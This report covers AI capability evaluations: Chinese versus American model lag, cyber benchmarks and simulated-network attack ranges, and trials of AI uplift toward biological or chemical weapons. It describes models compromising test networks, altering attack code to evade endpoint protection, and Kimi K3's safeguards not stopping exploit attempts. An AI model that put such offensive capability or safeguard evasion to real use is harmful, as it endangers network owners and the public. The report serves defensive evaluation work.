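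Measurement error has little effect on the lag. If GPT-5's score was also about 800, the top American score rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score equals about two weeks of progress.

A gap in points and a gap in months can also change independently. Suppose the best Chinese model matches an American one released six months ago, and tomorrow an American company releases a model that scores 200 points above all others. The gap in points grows by 200, but the gap in months is still six because the Chinese model still matches the same American one.

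Several other groups have estimated the gap, and some of them compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI has used its index to make both comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. AISI has studied only cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a description of this work as AISI's first public analysis of the question, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the estimates. DeepSeek's technical paper gives the company's own estimate, which is quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

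| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
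| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | DeepSeek V4 with the frontier | 3–6 months |

CAISI's figure is towards the high end of the other estimates but within their range. There is less agreement about the trend. CAISI's May chart shows the American lead growing, while AISI found that the gap in cyber, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had shrunk. Both could be right, because CAISI's chart covers five domains and AISI's finding covers only cyber.

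### Does a model have one ability or several?

The formula gives each model a single ability, so a more able model should have better odds of success at both hacking and maths, by the same ratio. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a poor fit as one where a model fails easy tasks while passing much harder ones. DeepSeek V4's results show a mild version of this. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more, which should give it about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task, yet DeepSeek did slightly better on FrontierScience and on all three maths tests. The maths tests are small, and on a test of 30 problems a lead of five percentage points is one or two problems. None of the four leads is convincing alone, but the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would be ahead on all four tests.

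The July report on GLM-5.2 allows a more direct check because CAISI fitted the formula twice, once to tasks of every kind and once to cyber tasks alone. If models had only one ability, both fits should have matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model, apart from measurement error. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but in cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

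The two-month discrepancy is small, and error could account for some of it. Error is less likely to explain the software results. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 in the May evaluation, so a model can match Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks and fall well short of it at another kind of programming.

Even "cyber" may be too broad a category for comparing models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. But on the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, 71% to 66%.

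*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. It also cites an analysis in which Epoch AI found a second factor in benchmark scores, besides general capability, and nicknamed it "Claudiness". CAISI says it chose the single-ability version because it is simple and predicts well. That makes it a reasonable summary, but the cyber score is more useful to someone defending a network. Narrower scores are based on fewer tasks, though, which can make them less certain. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, one model's cyber score has an unusually wide interval because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

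CAISI changed its tests between the two reports, so they don't establish that China cut its overall lag from eight months to six between April and June. The July suite left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, and GLM-5.2 led by seven points on the eighth, a set of hacking puzzles. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 with an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Some of that difference probably comes from the change in tests.

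### Are the comparisons fair to Chinese models?

The most detailed criticism comes from Brand and Lambert (2026), who follow open models closely for the newsletter Interconnects. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, they trace the large gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 to three benchmarks: the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Simple averages support this. GPT-5.5 leads by 20 percentage points when each domain has equal weight and by 14 when each benchmark does. Removing those three benchmarks reduces the 14-point lead to 4.

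However, leaving out the three disputed benchmarks would introduce a different bias, because they are among those that leave the most room for models to differ. GPT-5.5 scores between 96% and 100% on the maths tests, so those tests could not show a large lead even if it had one. The decision to include the three should depend on whether they are fair tests.

Outsiders cannot easily judge PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions private. When benchmarks are public, developers can train on the questions or on close imitations of them. This may be why *How far behind are open models?* found a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, though the private tests may also cover different skills. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, but calls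 it naive and incorrect to explain their success by that alone.

Two of the three disputed benchmarks are not secret CAISI tests. A separate foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, and the hacking puzzles are public, so DeepSeek could run the puzzles itself. The puzzle score has another weakness, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest from a statistical fit. CAISI discloses this, but its July table gives a margin of error for every result except this one.

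CAISI fixed the suite in advance, so it could not pick the benchmarks after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look weak. It could still have favoured areas where Chinese models had done badly before, such as software engineering and cyber, where its own 2025 evaluation had found the widest gaps. A security agency has good reason to test cyber skills whatever the earlier results were, but that does not determine how much they should count in an overall score.

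Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI runs the tests. Its agents work in a simple loop with a command line and a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert point out that scores on such tests suggest models cannot yet move whole applications to another programming language, although someone has already used one to move Bun, a widely used program, in a change of about a million lines. Better tools could raise the scores of both countries' models, so it is unclear whether they would widen or narrow the gap.

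CAISI gave every model the same loop and budget so that the results would be comparable. That suits a ranking, but an assessor who wants to know the most a model can do should let each model use its best tools. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and small choices in how testers do it can change scores. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI used a maths prompt published by the model's developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

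The remaining objection is that CAISI may have a political motive. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap, not a growing one. The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also announced that "American AI dominates" when the 2025 evaluation came out.

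The reports are more balanced than that. In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its 2025 finding on cost. CAISI's formula, weights and most of its benchmarks are public, so critics could identify the three influential tests from public information. But outsiders cannot fully repeat the work because they don't have the PortBench questions.

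CAISI is less balanced when it contrasts its findings with DeepSeek's own claims. CAISI says that DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models about two months old. But CFR points out that DeepSeek wrote in the same technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", so the two sides disagree less than CAISI's summary suggests.

Chinese outlets also publish measures that make China's models look good. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%. Near the top of a test, a small percentage gap can hide a large difference in failure rates. A model that solves 96% of tasks fails four times as often as one that solves 99%.

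### What a lag tells a defence planner

A lag is most useful as a rough warning time. If a closed American model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and the lag is 4 to 8 months, planners should expect a similar open-weight model between May and September. They should try to have vulnerable systems repaired by May. These dates are uncertain because Epoch's estimates of China's lag have ranged from 4 to 14 months.

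Policy can also change the lag. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said that American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and tougher defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), might widen the gap to an estimated nine months. Epoch's latest comparison in that article put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Extending CAISI's straight lines for several years assumes that none of these conditions change.

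The lag covers only publicly released models, not those that companies keep private or that armed forces build. It also doesn't measure how many people use a model. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point, although CAISI rated Kimi more capable. Download figures may matter more than capability scores to a government worried about dependence on Chinese models.

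The American lead is also of little use for judging the danger from criminals, because CAISI tested the leading American models with their filters switched off, and the public cannot get those versions. If a hospital wants to know whether its network could withstand an attacker using GLM-5.2, it learns almost nothing from the fact that GPT-5.5 is better.

A weaker model may also be good enough if the attacker can fail with little consequence and try again. On the task in the worked example, GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time and DeepSeek V4 half the time. If each attempt is independent, DeepSeek V4 has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so an attacker who can try five times loses little by using it. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. GPT-5.5's advantage also matters again if a defender can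 detect and block the first attempt.

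## Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack

A model that scores well on separate cyber tasks may still fail to take an attack from a first foothold to control of a whole network. Testers measure the separate skills with isolated puzzles and attacks on flaws in real software. To see whether a model can combine those skills, they use a cyber range, a simulated network in which they can score an attack step by step. Range tests are the closest to a real attack, but ranges can take months to build, so few exist.

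### Puzzles, exploits and ranges

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a piece of text (the flag) behind a weakness in a self-contained system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. AISI has 96 tasks that each test a single skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Of those, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

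Solving a puzzle shows that a model has a skill, but the conditions are favourable. Somebody designed the system to be breakable, and the model does not have to choose a target or decide what to do next.

Exploit development is harder because the target is real software. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a fully working exploit for any of them. The model is told which flaw to exploit, so the benchmark does not measure whether it could find the flaw itself.

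*ExploitBench* (2026) tests models on 41 software flaws and divides the process of exploiting each one into 16 stages. Early stages include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Without the intermediate stages, a model that almost succeeded would score zero, the same as one that never started. Among the publicly available models in the paper, only GPT-5.5 reached the last stage. It did so on one flaw, and only when it worked through its developer's own command-line tool. A model that was not public reached the last stage on 18 flaws.

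A real intrusion strings dozens of tasks together across many machines, and over a long chain a small gain in reliability makes a large difference. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends it:

*chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing each step)³²*

A model that completes each step 93% of the time would finish about one attack in ten. At 98.4% per step, it would finish six in ten. This calculation is too strict, because an agent can often retry a step, but it shows why a small improvement in skill at each step can sharply increase the number of completed attacks.

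### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could break in from outside. AISI and CAISI limit each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

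| Model | Results published | Average step reached | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. Its ten runs reached step 22 on average, but three reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about step 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6.

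AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished 6 runs in 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 finished 3 in 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 runs in 10 on Cooling Tower, a range built around the systems that run industrial equipment. No model had completed that range before. The first version's failure there was poor evidence about industrial attacks, because that version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later results show that a government can't assume one test result will hold, since a developer can improve a model without changing its name.

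Runs cost little compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest, was also the weakest of the three, and did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall either because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

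### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights for anyone to download by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, so defenders had an estimate of the model's abilities before the weights were due. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a small selection of tests, and they called the results preliminary.

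On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average is close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That five-month gap is consistent with AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months.

The difference was starker on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, because the benchmark gives credit for the earlier stages. The overall score therefore doesn't show how often a model can take over the target.

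UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. As in CAISI's earlier comparisons, they tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access. One success is enough to show that this is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed.

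### How much ten runs can establish

If a model completes one run in ten, its true success rate could be well above or below 10%. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, which contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For the lower end, one looks for the rate *p* at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs:

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025*

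The answer is about 0.3%. For the upper end, one looks for the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding once or not at all, which is about 45%. The same method gives these intervals for the other results:

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3, range) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 (first Mythos Preview, range) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview, range) | 26% to 88% |
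| 7 of 10 (best result in July, range) | 35% to 93% |
| 0 of 41 (Kimi K3, exploits) | 0% to 9% |
| 20 of 41 (strongest models' average, exploits) | 33% to 65% |

Kimi K3's interval on the range overlaps with those of the strongest models, so the completed runs alone leave some doubt about how far apart they are. But overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good. If Kimi K3, with one completion, had the same true rate as a model with six, chance would split their seven completions at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. For a model with seven completions, the figure is 2%. The two versions of Mythos Preview had three and six completions, and chance would produce a gap that large about 37% of the time. The newer version's first completions of Cooling Tower are further reason to think it had improved.

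The exploit results are stronger evidence that Kimi K3 is well behind, because their intervals are far apart. The average step reached is also evidence, because a run that stops at step 15 counts for more than one that stops at step 3, although the steps are not equally hard.

The uncertainty is large for someone defending a network. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one success needs 22 independent runs if the true success rate is 10%. That number falls to 4 at the top of Kimi K3's interval and rises to several hundred at the bottom.

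### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. It timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI can estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

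If the time horizon grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals:

*horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)*

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an estimated upper bound. In February 2026 AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months for models since late 2024. A task length of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower pace and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

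Other groups have found similar rates. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long AI agents can work alone, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024. The agreement makes these estimates more credible, but Lyptus used METR's method, so a fault in the method could affect both.

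Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because measuring a time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI's tasks were too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too when AISI removed the token limit. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

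The limit on tokens also affects the estimate. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones, so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit probably hides some of the capability and some of the acceleration. The estimate depends less on which models AISI includes. Leaving out any one of the earlier models gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

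### Adding defences

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm might lead a security team to disconnect the compromised machine. AISI's designers also built a route through the network, whereas a real network may have no route that an intruder could find, or may have one that its owners don't know about.

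Some researchers added defences to these tests in 2026. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests AI attackers on the same networks with and without AI defenders, which range from a guard at a single chokepoint to more elaborate arrangements across many machines. The drop in the attackers' success shows how effective the defence is. However, a weak defender would make the attacker look stronger than it is. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark that includes protective software on individual machines, found that models could alter their attack code to get past this software.

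AISI responded by building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a separate workstation for administrators and runs automated endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Nobody deliberately built in a route for an attacker to follow. AISI gave each model network access but no login details, with the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section.

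AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

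Twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's true success rate on this network between 74% and 100%. More runs would narrow that range but would not show whether the model could break into a different network.

The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. A faulty router setting let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error does not explain the difference between the models. But it makes the result weak evidence of whether a model could break in from outside. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no security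 team to respond to an attack.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. But the findings don't set a minimum for the chance of success against a real company, which might have a security team and no faulty router.

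Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models, acting on their own, could compromise some share of British company networks. The claim is plausible because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, a point Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* attributes to Haigh. But it is hard to test, because "some share" could mean one network in a hundred or one in three.

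Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. That date is less certain because AISI had warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Haigh also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the NCSC's own forecast of May 2025.

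AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy. It also plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside it, which would show how much starting inside helped the Astra models.

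## Uplift: how much AI adds to a novice's chance of making a biological or chemical weapon

In AISI's cyber ranges, the model carried out the attack itself. A biological or chemical weapon still requires a person to do the laboratory work, so testers have to measure how much a model helps that person. Most public studies look at novices, because far more people would be dangerous if AI could replace years of training.

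### A difference and a ratio

If *p₁* is a person's chance of success with AI and *p₀* is the same person's chance using other available means, researchers can express uplift in two ways:

*difference = p₁ − p₀*

*ratio = p₁ / p₀*

Uplift can be expressed as a ratio or a difference, and the two can leave very different impressions. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance of finishing a hard task from 0.1% to 0.5%. The ratio is 5, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. On an easier task, AI raises the chance from 40% to 60%, so the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 20 points. If 1,000 novices tried each task, AI would add four successes on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. A government that wants to know how many more attacks would succeed therefore needs the difference.

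A person cannot make the same first attempt both with and without AI, so researchers run randomised controlled trials. They assign people to groups by chance, give one group AI and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. People who follow confident but wrong advice may do worse than people who get no advice.

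The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. In the trials below, that group had the internet without AI, so the trials measure what AI as a whole adds to the internet. A government deciding how to treat one new model needs to know what that model adds to those people already have, which could be much less. As free models improve, the internet without AI also becomes a less realistic baseline.

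### Why a high exam score is not uplift

AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. Experts with PhDs or similar experience average 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% on the biology set, about 60% higher than the experts' average. On questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, experts score 44% and the best models did almost 90% better than that.

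These scores do not measure uplift, because no novice takes part and there is nothing to compare the result with. A model could answer every question correctly and still not help a person who cannot keep cells alive, while one with a mediocre score might help a great deal if it supplied the one thing a person lacked. AISI says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

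*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that each way of testing for misuse assumes a different kind of attacker. An automated exam in effect assumes an attacker who can extract all the information the model contains and put it into practice.

Researchers can measure uplift by giving an exam to people with and without AI. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

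The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The novices evidently didn't make full use of the models, either because they asked the wrong questions or because they misused the answers, so a model's own score overstates how much it helps a novice. Even the novices' scores are weak evidence of practical skill, because the study involved no laboratory work.

### Plans that experts grade

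Writing a plan is closer to carrying out an attack than answering exam questions is, because the person has to choose the steps and put them in order. In an early study of such planning, published in 2024, the American research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. But with 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and the models it tested dated from the summer of 2023. The study matters now mainly for its design, which later researchers followed on a larger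 scale.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested one of the company's models before release. The study's 527 novices wrote plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear areas. Some had the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

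The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. The model had to raise the average score on at least one measure by at least a tenth of the scale, the gain had to be statistically significant, and both conditions had to hold for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, not the chemical or biological ones. The biological plans raised the least concern overall.

Experts judged the model's chemical instruction to be at expert level or above in 69% of cases, but the chemical plans people made with its help were not materially better than those made with a search engine. On average, the experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans about an 11% chance of leading to the delivery of a weapon, and the AI-assisted biological plans about 7%.

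A finding of "no material uplift" can still include some uplift, though. A model that helped greatly with new plans but not at all with revisions would not have met the test for material uplift. The revised chemical plans did improve in their non-scientific parts. In at least one area, the model made one kind of plan, new or revised, significantly better and the other significantly worse.

Amazon then trained the model further, updated its filters and reported that a retest found no area above the threshold. The company was testing its own product against criteria its staff had helped to write, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the test. The experts could only estimate whether each plan would work, which is a harder problem to solve because carrying one out would be unethical.

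### AISI's virus-recovery protocols

AISI's best-known uplift result also concerns written work, but participants wrote narrower instructions, and AISI used laboratory work to check its scoring method. Non-experts had to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recreating a virus from scratch, which is called virus recovery. AISI found that the group using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with the group using the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

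Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are not the same as likelihood. A ratio of odds is close to a ratio of chances only when success is rare in both groups:

| If this share succeeded with the internet alone | then this share succeeded with AI | so AI users were this many times as likely to succeed |
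|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI's statement of the result does not include the two success rates, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. They also cannot calculate the difference between the rates, which a government would need to estimate the number of extra successes. All three rows still describe a substantial effect, and the lower end of the interval, 2.8, is well above 1.

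Judging by the width of the interval, AISI must have had at least about 260 protocols if it compared two equal groups in the simplest way and used a 95% interval. The number of people could be smaller if each wrote more than one protocol.

AISI scores AI-written protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. An AI judge gives the scores, and AISI checked that the scale works by having people try selected protocols in a laboratory. This check supports the scoring method, but a reader of Transformer's article might wrongly conclude that it shows the novices could have followed their own protocols.

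AISI sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but this means outsiders cannot judge how hard the tasks were or how much a "feasible" protocol depends on the skill of the person using it.

AISI has also run laboratory studies, and says that novices using a model can succeed at hard tasks. Its summary doesn't include a success rate for novices without a model, so the result doesn't show uplift. AISI also reports that participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, but the most diligent participants may have used it more and succeeded because they worked harder.

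### Trials at the bench

Laboratory trials use harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous ones. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

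This apparently large effect could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten participants were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would end up in the AI group 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

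Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

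The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally use, so the filters cannot explain a weak result.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that modelled how to make a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

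| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

### Four successes against five

The bottom row shows the trial's main result. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

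The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was minus 1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation puts its interval from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. An improvement of 7 points would double the internet group's success rate. The results are therefore consistent with AI lowering a novice's chances, leaving them unchanged or doubling them.

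Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish: 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31). They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. In a group of 77, nine or ten people would be expected to finish if AI doubled the odds, and about 13 if it tripled them.

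By the usual formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than three times as many as Active Site had. The trial's firmest finding is that there was no effect as large as the one the researchers had planned for, since an effect of that size would almost certainly have shown up.

The individual tasks have more successes to compare. The AI group did better on four of the five, and in the cell task it succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group completed the step. This result is weaker than it sounds because the steps are not independent, as anyone who has reached the fifth step of a task has usually completed the fourth.

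The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate uses the same data as the main result, so it is better treated as a prediction to test in the next trial than as a second finding. It suggests a modest benefit, and is stronger evidence against a large effect than against no effect.

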